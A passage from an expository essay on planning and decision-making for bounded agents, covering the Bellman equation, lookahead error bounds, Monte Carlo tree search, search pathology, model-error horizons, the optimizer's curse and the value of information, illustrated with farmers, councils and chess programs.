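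Lopez-Wild wants a standard that applies to everyone, and so assumes only that an agent can do nothing that a computer program could not. Even this assumption rules out some credences that de Finetti allowed, such as those for a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 although one is certain to win. Suppose a program has to estimate, to within a tenth, the probability that the winner is in a certain set, and receives the set as an endless list of facts about which numbers it contains. The program must answer after reading finitely many of these facts. If it has read that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are all in the set, the set may contain every whole number, in which case the probability is 1, or stop at 1,000, in which case it is 0. No answer is within a tenth of both, and the same problem arises however many facts the program reads before answering.

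The result holds for any real agent, but it helps little with Savage's problem. Lopez-Wild's agents have unlimited time and memory, so they can compute the millionth digit of pi and have no justification for a credence of 0.1 in any particular value. Lopez-Wild also notes that updating on evidence is not always computable, and that nobody yet has a computable version of the Dutch book theorem.

None of these theories explains why 0.1 is a better credence than 0.9 for someone who has not computed the digit. Hacking's rules allow either, as long as the credences for the ten digits add up to 1.

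### Planning for the worst case

An agent could avoid all this by not using probabilities. The best-known rule of this kind, maximin, is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Chess programs apply it to the opponent's replies, which makes sense because the opponent is looking for the worst one. Even in chess, maximin sometimes can't distinguish between moves. In a position that is lost against perfect play, every move has the same worst case, yet a good player chooses the move that makes the opponent's win hardest to find.

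Maximin does worse when nobody is trying to bring about the worst outcome. In an example the economist John Harsanyi gave in 1975, a New Yorker has a choice between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago, but he would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he should stay, however safe flying is. If he might also die in a New York street, the two worst cases are equally bad, and maximin gives him no reason to prefer either job.

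Distant outcomes make both faults worse, because almost any action could lead to disaster if the agent follows its consequences far enough. Suppose that without a new bridge, slow ambulances will lead to 40 deaths in a town over eighty years. The bridge would prevent all of them, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will collapse and kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 40 without the bridge and 0.0001 with it. A council using maximin would still reject the bridge, because 100 deaths are worse than 40, and it would do the same if the chance of collapse were one in a trillion. If the council also considers that a war or an epidemic could kill everyone in the town whether or not it builds, both options have the same worst case and maximin favours neither.

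The council could get sensible advice again by ignoring outcomes too unlikely to matter, but it would first have to judge how likely they are. It doesn't need exact numbers, which is why some theories use a set of probability functions. But it must treat a one-in-a-million collapse differently from a one-in-ten collapse, and a rule that considers only the worst case cannot do that.

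## How can an agent judge an action without following it to the end?

An agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities still can't follow every action to its last effect. It can instead look ahead a limited number of steps and estimate how good its situation will be after that. Chess programs work this way, and so can any agent whose problem unfolds in steps.

### The value of a state

Suppose a farmer rents a field with poor soil for two years, and each year she can plant wheat or clover. Wheat earns 10 on poor soil and 20 on rich soil, and always leaves the soil poor. Clover earns 4, but it makes poor soil rich with probability 0.8 and keeps rich soil rich. She prefers to earn money sooner, so she multiplies next year's earnings by a discount factor of 0.9.

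It is easiest to start with the second year. Nothing comes after it, so she will plant wheat and earn 20 if the soil is rich or 10 if it is poor. She can then compare the crops for the first year:

wheat: 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

clover: 4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10) = 20.2

She should plant clover. To work this out, all she needed to know about the second year was how much each kind of soil would be worth to her.

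The mathematician Richard Bellman turned this method into a general equation in the 1950s. Let V(s) be the value of a state s, meaning the most that an agent in s can expect to gain from then on. The Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + g × V(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, r is the immediate reward, g is the discount factor, and the sum is over every possible next state. Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same equation with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. If there are finitely many states, the rewards are bounded and g is less than 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation. An agent that knew those values could act optimally by looking one step ahead.

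If the farmer owns the field forever, her best plan is to plant clover on poor soil and wheat on rich soil. The Bellman equation then becomes

V(rich) = 20 + 0.9 × V(poor)

V(poor) = 4 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(rich) + 0.2 × V(poor)]

The solution is about 116.3 for a rich field and 107.0 for a poor one, so solving two equations replaces adding up an endless series of harvests. But the Bellman equation has one unknown for every state, and chess has too many positions for anyone to solve the equation for all of them. A bounded agent can instead use an evaluation function, which replaces V(s′) with a quick estimate.

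The farmer could use the prices of nearby fields. If poor fields sell for 90 and rich ones for 100, both prices are too low by 16 or more, but she still makes the right choice, because the prices differ by 10 and clover is better whenever a rich field is worth at least 8.3 more than a poor one. Prices of 110 and 115 are much closer to the true values, but they differ by only 5, so she would plant wheat every year and end up with 100 instead of 107. An evaluation function mainly has to get the differences between states right.

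Looking one year further ahead corrects this mistake. With the same prices of 110 and 115 at the end of the second year, a poor field is worth 10 + 0.9 × 110 = 109 after one year and a rich field is worth 20 + 0.9 × 110 = 119. The rich field is now worth 10 more, so she plants clover. Bertsekas's slides give the general result that repeating this calculation leads from any starting estimates to the true values. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by g or less.

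### Discounting and the lookahead bound

Discounting also limits how much an endless future can be worth. If an agent can gain at most 1 per step, everything after the first n steps is worth at most gⁿ/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. With g = 0.95, the whole future is worth at most 20, and everything after step 90 is worth at most 0.2. Without discounting, the later rewards may add up to any amount. Bertsekas notes that undiscounted problems usually have a final state, as a chess game does, after which nothing more is gained or lost.

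Discounting shortens the calculation but understates distant harms. A council that used a discount factor of 0.95 per year would count a bridge collapse in eighty years as less than 2% as bad as one today, even though it would do just as much harm.

Discounting also limits how much harm a poor evaluation function can do. Suppose an agent looks n steps ahead, its evaluation is never wrong by more than e, and it plans again after each step. The error is n steps away, so it changes the estimated value of an action by at most gⁿe. The agent might overrate a bad action by that much and underrate a good one by the same amount, so it might choose an action that is worse by 2gⁿe. If it does this at every step, its total loss is at most

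2gⁿe × (1 + g + g² + …) = 2gⁿe / (1 − g)

With g = 0.95 and e = 1, the bound is 38 for one step of lookahead, about 14 for 20 steps and about 1.8 for 60. Singh and Yee published the one-step version in 1994, slightly improving on a 1987 result by Bertsekas. Their bound mattered at the time because it showed that small errors in estimated values could not lead to arbitrarily bad decisions.

The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses are often far smaller. The farmer who relied on prices of 90 and 100 lost nothing, although the bound allowed a loss of 306. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bertsekas explains this by comparing lookahead to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curve with a straight line. Once the evaluation is close enough to the truth, the loss shrinks faster than the evaluation error and is often negligible.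 With longer lookahead, a less accurate evaluation can be close enough.

The bound also assumes that the agent searches all n steps completely and has a correct model of them. Suppose clover really makes poor soil rich only half the time. Planting it on poor soil is then a mistake that loses the farmer about 10 in total. If she believes the probability is 0.8, she will make this mistake however far ahead she looks. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses lookahead when both the model and the evaluation are approximate. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives a bound of this kind, with one added term for errors in the model and another for a search that misses the best plan. Searching deeper reduces the effect of the evaluation error but does not correct the model, and in some cases it makes the decision worse.

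### Where to stop searching

A search with a fixed depth can stop at a misleading moment. Suppose the last move a chess program searches is its queen capturing a defended pawn. Counting pieces at that point shows a gain of one pawn, but the opponent's next move captures the queen, which is worth about nine pawns. Shannon therefore advised in 1950 that programs should evaluate only fairly quiet positions. Most programs now continue past their normal depth until they have resolved any captures.

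I. J. Good, who read chess scores as odds of winning, classified positions by how much a little more analysis would probably change their estimated value. A position is quiescent if the estimate would probably stay about the same, and agitated if it would probably change a lot. An agent should therefore devote more of its search to agitated positions, as long as they are likely enough to arise.

Resolving captures doesn't prevent another error, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in the 1970s. Suppose a program searches six single moves ahead, and its trapped bishop falls on the sixth. If the program first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the bishop falls on the eighth move instead, beyond the search. The search then shows only a lost pawn, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is again due to fall on the sixth move, so the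 program gives up another pawn. It ends up losing the bishop and both pawns.

The program made these choices because a search to a depth of six cannot distinguish a delayed loss from a prevented one. A council that judges its plans by their cost over five years can make the same mistake if it postpones a bridge repair to the sixth year in every new plan, while the repair gets steadily more expensive.

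### Sampling the future

When chance affects the outcome, each action can lead to many states. A shop that stocks 50 products, with up to 20 of each on the shelf, has about 10⁶⁶ possible combinations of stock levels. The shopkeeper can't consider them all, but she can simulate tomorrow's sales ten times and average the results. As with an opinion poll, the accuracy depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

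Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng used this idea in a 2002 method called sparse sampling. For each action, the agent draws C possible next states from a simulator. From each of those, it draws C more for each action, and so on for n steps. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point. With k actions, this takes about (kC)ⁿ simulated steps, regardless of the number of states. With two actions and ten samples, looking five steps ahead takes about 3.2 million simulated steps, and looking ten ahead takes about 10 trillion. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that for any method that has only a simulator, the number of simulated steps needed grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

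Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers developed for the board game Go in 2006, concentrates on the promising ones. The program repeats the following steps many times:

1. It follows moves it has already tried until it reaches a new position.
2. It adds this position to its tree.
3. It estimates the position's value, originally by playing random moves to the end of the game.
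4. It updates the average result of every move that led there.

In the first step the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to follow the move with the highest value of

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose that in 100 visits a program has tried one move 70 times with an average of 0.60, a second 25 times with an average of 0.55, and a third 5 times with an average of 0.40. With c = 1, their scores are 0.86, 0.98 and 1.36, so it tries the third move next, despite its poor average. If the move keeps doing badly, its score soon drops below the others.

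A search like this can go far deeper along a few lines than an exhaustive one. But if only one of the opponent's replies refutes a move, the move's average result may look too good until the program has tried that reply many times.

Engineers use a similar method called model predictive control, in which a machine plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites both methods as cases where looking several steps ahead worked clearly better than looking only one.

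### Judgement learned from past search

An agent can also do much of its searching in advance. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It trained a neural network on the results to estimate who would win from a given position, and used these estimates in place of random games. The network can apply what it learned from many past games in one quick calculation.

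Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without exploring any replies.

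The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

But its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign lost games, whereas programs play on; the two groups' ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

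Search still helped networks that already had good judgement. In one chess tournament, AlphaZero's value network was rated 1,992 alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search per move. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, the ratings were 2,418 and 2,858. Under the rating formula, Leela's 440-point gain means that the version with search should score about 93% of the points against the version without it.

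The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In one game, a smaller version of the network passed over a checkmate in three moves to start one in five, and nothing ensured that its next move would continue the same plan. Switching plans like this sometimes led to a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by having Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all looked more than 99% certain to win, so the network's play still involved some search. Discounting would at least have distinguished the two checkmates. With a factor of 0.99 per move, a win in three is worth 0.970 and a win in five is worth 0.951.

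*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes networks designed to play well rather than to imitate Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues report that these networks play better than their own networks of similar size and need less computation. One of them recognises fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Search has difficulty with fortresses because the side with more material still seems to be ahead after 20 or 30 moves without progress. The network's learned judgement replaces a search that would have to be extremely deep.

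A network that does not search may still look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied one of Leela's networks on chess puzzles with a single best line of play. They could predict the move its side would play after the opponent's reply in that line, with 92% accuracy, from the network's internal activity while it was choosing its current move. Learned values may therefore reflect some lookahead as well as the results of past search.

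### Planning in larger units

An agent can also look further ahead without searching more steps by making each step bigger. A traveller who chooses among three roads at each of 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion routes to compare. If she already knows six good routes from each landmark to other landmarks five junctions away, she can cover the same distance in four choices, with only 1,296 combinations to compare.

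In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the mathematics of what they called options. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The Bellman equation still applies, but the immediate reward becomes everything the agent gains during the option, and the discount becomes gᵏ for an option that lasts k steps. A traveller who chooses only among whole routes she knows may miss a shortcut that leaves one of them halfway, so the benefit of planning with options depends on how good the routes are.

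*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, a 2025 study, measured how far ahead people plan. Participants used a finger to trace a path across a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. In some problems they could go to the nearest gem each time. In others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan a sequence of up to eight gems. The study measured depth in gems, each of which could be several steps away, so a plan five gems deep covered many more than five steps. People tended to start with a plan about as deep as the problem required.

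### How far ahead do people look?

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether people who become better at a game look further ahead or judge positions better. In the study's game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

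Planning can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred it from people's moves with a computer model. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and giving each a weight. It explores the most promising continuations first and drops the ones that look bad. It also randomly leaves out some patterns, to imitate lapses of attention. After being fitted to 40 people's games, the model predicted 40.8% of their moves in positions not used for fitting, far more than chance. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play that the fitted model found.

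Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, and their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the improvement to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. The players' judgement of how much each pattern was worth got slightly worse, which reduced the gain by 6.6 points. Planning depth and attention also improved among 1,000 users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games. Their judgement improved as well, but it had started out worse than the laboratory group's.

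In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but did not play better, as measured by their ratings. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

The estimated depths of four to six moves are less certain than the changes in them. They are higher than earlier studies had found and than the players reported. The model often continues searching after its choice is settled, and the estimates fell when the researchers made it stop earlier. Under a range of stopping rules, the estimates still increased with practice.

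It is also unclear how well the result applies to chess, where players need years to learn which patterns matter. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) describe the study's game as relatively simple and place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues think recognition and search are connected. Their more expert players better remembered the patterns used in the model, and someone who recognises patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time.

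People who have never played a game seem to look far fewer moves ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 238 people the rules of unfamiliar board games, drawn from a set of 121, and asked how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. The best model of their answers simulated about six complete games in which both players looked only one move ahead and used simple goals taken from the rules. It accounted for 81% of the variation in the average answers, about as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. A model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for 65% and evaluated about 500 times as many positions. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result of perfect play, which accounted for 62% of the variation in people's answers.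 A few simulated games can therefore give a fair idea of how a game will end, even when the simulated players look only one move ahead.

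## When does looking further ahead make a decision worse?

Looking further ahead usually improves a decision, but it isn't guaranteed to. The lookahead bound in the previous section limits only how large an agent's loss can be. The actual loss can rise while that limit falls, and in a game without discounting the limit doesn't fall at all. Looking further ahead can also make a decision worse when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate, or when the agent chooses the highest of several uncertain estimates.

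### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Chess programs use a method called minimax, which evaluates the positions at the end of the search and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered games in which searching deeper with minimax leads to worse moves. Researchers call this search pathology.

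Looking further ahead can make a decision worse even in a small game tree. Suppose each player always has two moves. In a winning position, one move keeps the win and the other loses it, while in a losing position both moves lose. An evaluation function labels every position as won or lost, with an independent 10% chance of error for each label.

Anna has to choose between move A, which wins, and move B, which loses. Suppose she evaluates the two resulting positions directly, labeling each a win or a loss. With probability 0.81 both labels are right, and she picks A. With probability 0.18 the labels are the same, and she has to guess. Altogether she picks A 90% of the time.

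Now suppose she looks one move further, at her opponent's replies. After A, both replies leave her winning, so A looks won only if both labels are right:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

After B, one reply beats her and the other is a blunder. B looks won if the label on the first reply is wrong and the label on the second is right:

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The chance of misjudging A has almost doubled, from 10% to 19%, while the chance of misjudging B has fallen only to 9%. Anna now picks A 86% of the time. If she searches deeper still, the same thing happens again at every level:

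| Moves searched | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that for an infinite family of game trees, the choice of move approaches a random one as the search gets deeper, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. A deeper search is more likely to give all the available moves the same value, which leaves the program to pick one blindly.

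The effect also occurs in a game that people could play. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983), a computer program played thousands of rounds of a game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of a board is randomly marked as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns dividing the board into equal strips and discarding all but one, until one square remains and the player it is marked for wins. The program evaluated a position by counting the squares marked for each player.

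With five strips per turn and seven turns left, the program had to choose between a winning move and a losing one. It was right 59.4% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 53.8% of the time when it looked five ahead. When it looked six ahead, it was always right, because the count identifies winning positions without error one move from the end. But with only two strips per turn, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.1%.

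### Why chess mostly escapes

Pearl calculated how much more accurate an evaluation function must become near the end of a game for deeper search to improve decisions. For one class of games, Nau reports, its errors must fall by more than half with each extra level of search. The requirement is milder in Anna's tree, where small errors roughly double with every two moves of depth, but the labels' errors would still have to halve every two moves to keep deeper search from making decisions worse. Counting pieces in chess is unlikely to gain accuracy that fast. Yet chess programs play better when they search deeper, so chess must differ from these games in some other way.

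Chess differs from Pearl's game partly because neighbouring chess positions are related. A player who is a rook ahead will usually still be a rook ahead after the next move, whereas the strips of a board in Pearl's game are unrelated. Nau tested this with a second game that has the same rules but a different way of marking the board. Each strip that a division could produce adds a point to all its squares or subtracts one from them, and a square's final total determines who wins on it. Squares that stay together for longer therefore tend to have similar totals. With five strips per turn and seven turns left, the program's accuracy rose from 96.9% when it looked one move ahead to 99.8% when it looked five ahead. Strong positions mostly lead to other strong positions in this game, so a single misjudged reply is less likely to change the decision.

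Chess games can also end early. Pearl found that the pathology disappeared when he added endings at random throughout the tree. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, this happens once the chance that any given position ends the game exceeds a threshold. A deeper search finds more checkmates, whose values don't need to be estimated.

The choice of mathematical model may also explain part of the puzzle. Anna's labels can only be right or completely wrong, but most evaluation functions give a graded score. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) describes a model in which positions have graded true values, and reports that treating the evaluation errors suitably is enough to remove the pathology.

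Even so, looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such pathological situations in two chess endgames, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, and a modified version of the board game kalah. *Thinking Too Much*, a study of route-finding on maps from commercial computer games, reports that researchers have also found pathology when a single agent searches without an opponent. These computer games need fast responses, so a deeper search that doesn't improve the route is especially wasteful. These results concern particular situations, and a program can search too deeply in some of them while still gaining from deeper search overall.

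### Small errors in a model

Unlike a chess program, which is given the rules, most agents have to learn from experience how the world responds to their actions. Small errors in what they learn grow as they predict further ahead. Suppose a council's model assumes that a town of 20,000 people will grow by 1.5% a year, but the true rate is 1%. After ten years the forecast is 5% too high. After eighty years the forecast is about 66,000 people, 48% more than the actual population of about 44,000.

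Errors can also grow when a model builds a long forecast out of short steps, as the weather models do. After several mistaken steps, the model may be predicting from a situation unlike any in its data, where it is likely to make larger mistakes.

Distant forecasts can fail even without chaos. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues point out that even a system that repeats the same cycle forever is practically impossible to forecast very far ahead with a slightly wrong model. If a tide model's cycle is 1% too long, the model is half a cycle behind after fifty cycles and predicts low tide when the tide is high.

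One remedy is to train the model on distant predictions instead of on the next step. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues proved that a model fitted to long forecasts should also do well on short ones, while a model fitted to short forecasts does worse on long ones. But fitting to long forecasts is harder, because tiny changes to the model's parameters have large effects on distant predictions. This sensitivity grows exponentially with forecast length in chaotic systems and linearly in repeating ones. The proofs assume plenty of data and a model that is already roughly right.

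### Planning with a shorter horizon

If distant predictions are bad enough, an agent may do better to ignore them, even when it cares about the distant future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 randomly generated problems. Each problem had ten states and two actions, and from any state, each action could lead to five of the ten states with random probabilities. The agent's actual success was always measured with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

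The agent had to estimate the probabilities and rewards from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, so it saw each combination of state and action between 2.5 and 25 times on average. It then worked out the best plan for its estimated model, using a planning discount factor from 0 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues scored every plan in the true problem with the true discount factor, and repeated the process with 1,000 data sets of each size.

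Planning with the true discount factor was usually a mistake. The loss was high for very short horizons, fell to a minimum, and rose again for long ones. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of fewer than three steps, and increased as the agent got more data. The agent solved each estimated problem exactly, so limits on computing time played no part.

To explain the result, Jiang and colleagues counted how many plans could be best. With a discount factor of 0, only the plan that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible plans, and at a high enough discount factor at least 256 of them could be best, depending on the probabilities of moving between states. An agent choosing from so many plans is more likely to overfit, picking one that looks good only because of accidents in its data.

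They also proved that the loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures what the agent loses by ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks to zero as the planning discount factor approaches the true one. The second measures the harm from errors in the estimated model. It grows with the planning discount factor and shrinks with more data. This bound helps explain why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is too loose to identify which one. In these experiments the loss can't exceed 100, and the bound is close to 100 or above it at every planning discount factor.

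The problems also favoured short horizons. Each action leads at random to half of the states, so after a few steps it makes little difference where the agent started. In many real decisions, the starting point matters for longer. The poor field in the previous section is worth 107 if the farmer plants clover to enrich the soil. If she planned with a discount factor of 0.6, she would plant only wheat and end up with 100, even with a perfect model.

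### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain such results by dividing an estimate's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many sets of data. Variance is how much the estimate would scatter from one set to another. Ignoring the distant future adds bias but removes the variance that comes from predicting it.

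Suppose a council is estimating the benefits of a bridge. Its estimate of the benefits in the first ten years is right on average and has a variance of 1. The later benefits are really worth 3. The council's estimate of these is also right on average, but it has a variance of 25. If the two errors are independent, the average squared errors are

ignoring the later benefits: 3² + 1 = 10

including them: 0 + 1 + 25 = 26

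The council gets a better estimate by leaving out benefits it knows to be real. With ten times as much data, both variances would be a tenth as large. The errors would then be 9.1 and 2.6, and the council should include the later benefits.

Psychologists call it a less-is-more effect when people decide better by ignoring relevant information. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) applies a similar idea to everyday choices with unknown long-term effects.

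The council couldn't do this calculation, because it doesn't know that the later benefits are worth 3. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation as a practical substitute. The agent sets aside part of its data, uses the rest to make plans with several horizons, and tests each plan on a model built from the data it set aside. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. But the test still relies on short-term observations, so a plan can pass and still fail later if the world changes in ways that don't show up in those observations.

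The best horizon may also differ from one situation to another. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method in which an agent learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state, and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. In experiments, agents using this method learned good behaviour from less experience than those using fixed approaches.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model was exact but the agent could only sample from it. They used a form of Monte Carlo tree search on a standard test problem in which a robot collects rocks without knowing which are valuable. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward whether the agent had 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. With the same number of runs, a deeper search has fewer runs for each possible future.

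### The highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value can be misled even if each of its estimates is right on average. The option it picks is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so it will usually turn out worse than the agent expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

In a simple example, three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, so it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten such options and to about 2 with thirty.

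The disappointment is smaller if one option is clearly better than the rest, though it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction gives new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. When they differ by 2, it picks the best option 92% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21.

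*The optimizer's curse* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, discusses what happens when a plan includes later choices. Suppose a farmer will choose between two crops in each of the next ten years. Both crops are worth 10 every year, but her estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two such estimates averages 10.56. If she plans to grow whichever crop looks better each year and adds up the estimates, she will expect about 105.6 from a field that is worth 100. As Gelman stresses, the choices need not be bad, and here she loses nothing by choosing either crop. But she would mistakenly turn down an offer of 103 for the field. The more choices a plan contains, the more overestimates it can accumulate.

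The curse also leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, and that label is nearly exact. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are very unreliable, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins instead of about 50. Estimates for distant options are often unreliable in the same way, because their errors have had longer to grow.

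### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent believed about the option's value before making the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves and the prior mean is 0, the corrected value is

estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Here the noise variance measures how unreliable the estimate is. A very reliable estimate hardly changes, while a very unreliable one shrinks almost to 0.

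Suppose an agent is choosing between an option that pays off soon and one that pays off in the distant future. Both have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The near option has an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25, and the distant option has an estimate of 10 with a noise variance of 9. The corrected values are

near: 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

distant: 10 × 1 / (1 + 9) = 1

The distant option looked five times as good, but the agent should choose the near one.

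Someone who cares about the distant future can object to using the same prior for both. An action that affects many generations could do far more good or harm than one whose effects are over in a year, so its prior should be wider. If the distant option has a prior variance of 100, its corrected value is

10 × 100 / (100 + 9) ≈ 9.2

It now wins easily. It wins whenever its prior variance is above about 1.7, so a fairly small disagreement about the prior can reverse the decision.

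The estimate is some evidence about which prior is right. If the prior variance is 1, estimates of the distant option should have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so an estimate as high as 10 would be very surprising, whereas it would be quite ordinary if the variance is 100. An agent that began with 99% credence in the narrow prior and 1% in the wide one should give the distant option a corrected value of about 2.8, enough to beat the near option.

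But a surprisingly high estimate can also mean that the estimate is less reliable than the agent thought. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 99, an estimate of 10 is just as ordinary, and the corrected value is only 0.1. Suppose the agent began with 10% credence in this explanation, 1% in the wide prior and 89% in the original assumptions. The distant option's corrected value is then about 0.94, which is again lower than the near option's.

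The agent therefore has to judge whether distant stakes really vary that much or its distant estimates are just very poor. The estimate of 10 doesn't help, because it fits both explanations about equally well. A record of how similar estimates turned out would help, but for effects a century away the agent would need estimates made a century ago.

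## How long should an agent think before acting?

An agent with a doubtful estimate can look for more evidence or think longer before it acts. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if the added delay and effort have no downside, doing so never lowers the expected utility of the agent's decision.

The walker in the first section takes her umbrella, which is worth 5, because leaving it at home has an expected utility of only 4. Suppose she can first check a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, in wet weather and dry. There is a 56% chance that it will predict rain, in which case she'll take the umbrella. If it predicts a dry day, her credence in rain will fall from 0.6 to 0.27, and leaving the umbrella at home will be worth 7.27. The expected utility of checking first is therefore

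0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 6

The forecast is worth 1 to her. If it were right only 55% of the time, a prediction of dry weather would leave her credence in rain at 0.55. She would take the umbrella either way, so checking the forecast would be worth nothing.

The proof compares choosing an act after learning a result with choosing one before. Someone who learns the result first picks the best act for each possible result, so her expected utility is the average of those best values. Someone who chooses first has to pick one act for all the results. Learning first can't lower expected utility, because the person who learns the result could always ignore it and pick the act she would have picked without it. The philosopher Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage had already proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey sketched one on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

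Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Getting the information must not change the situation, as it does when someone lights a match to check that it is dry. The agent must also be certain that she will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best act.

The theorem also depends on how one defines expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, someone can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected him to take it alone. Under evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news of it would be, he should take only the closed box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, he expects $900,000 from doing so. Suppose he may look inside the closed box first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, so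 he expects only $101,000 and should refuse the free information. This can't happen under Savage's theory, which the proof uses.

### Thinking as a source of information

Skyrms showed that the theorem also covers pure thought, including the changes in probability that Good called dynamic, as long as the agent regards the coming change of mind as learning. For example, supposing that she will end up with a credence of 0.7 in a claim, she must now think it 70% likely to be true. Her present credence then equals the average of the credences she might end up with. So if she expects an hour's thought to make her more confident in a plan, on average, she should already be more confident in it.

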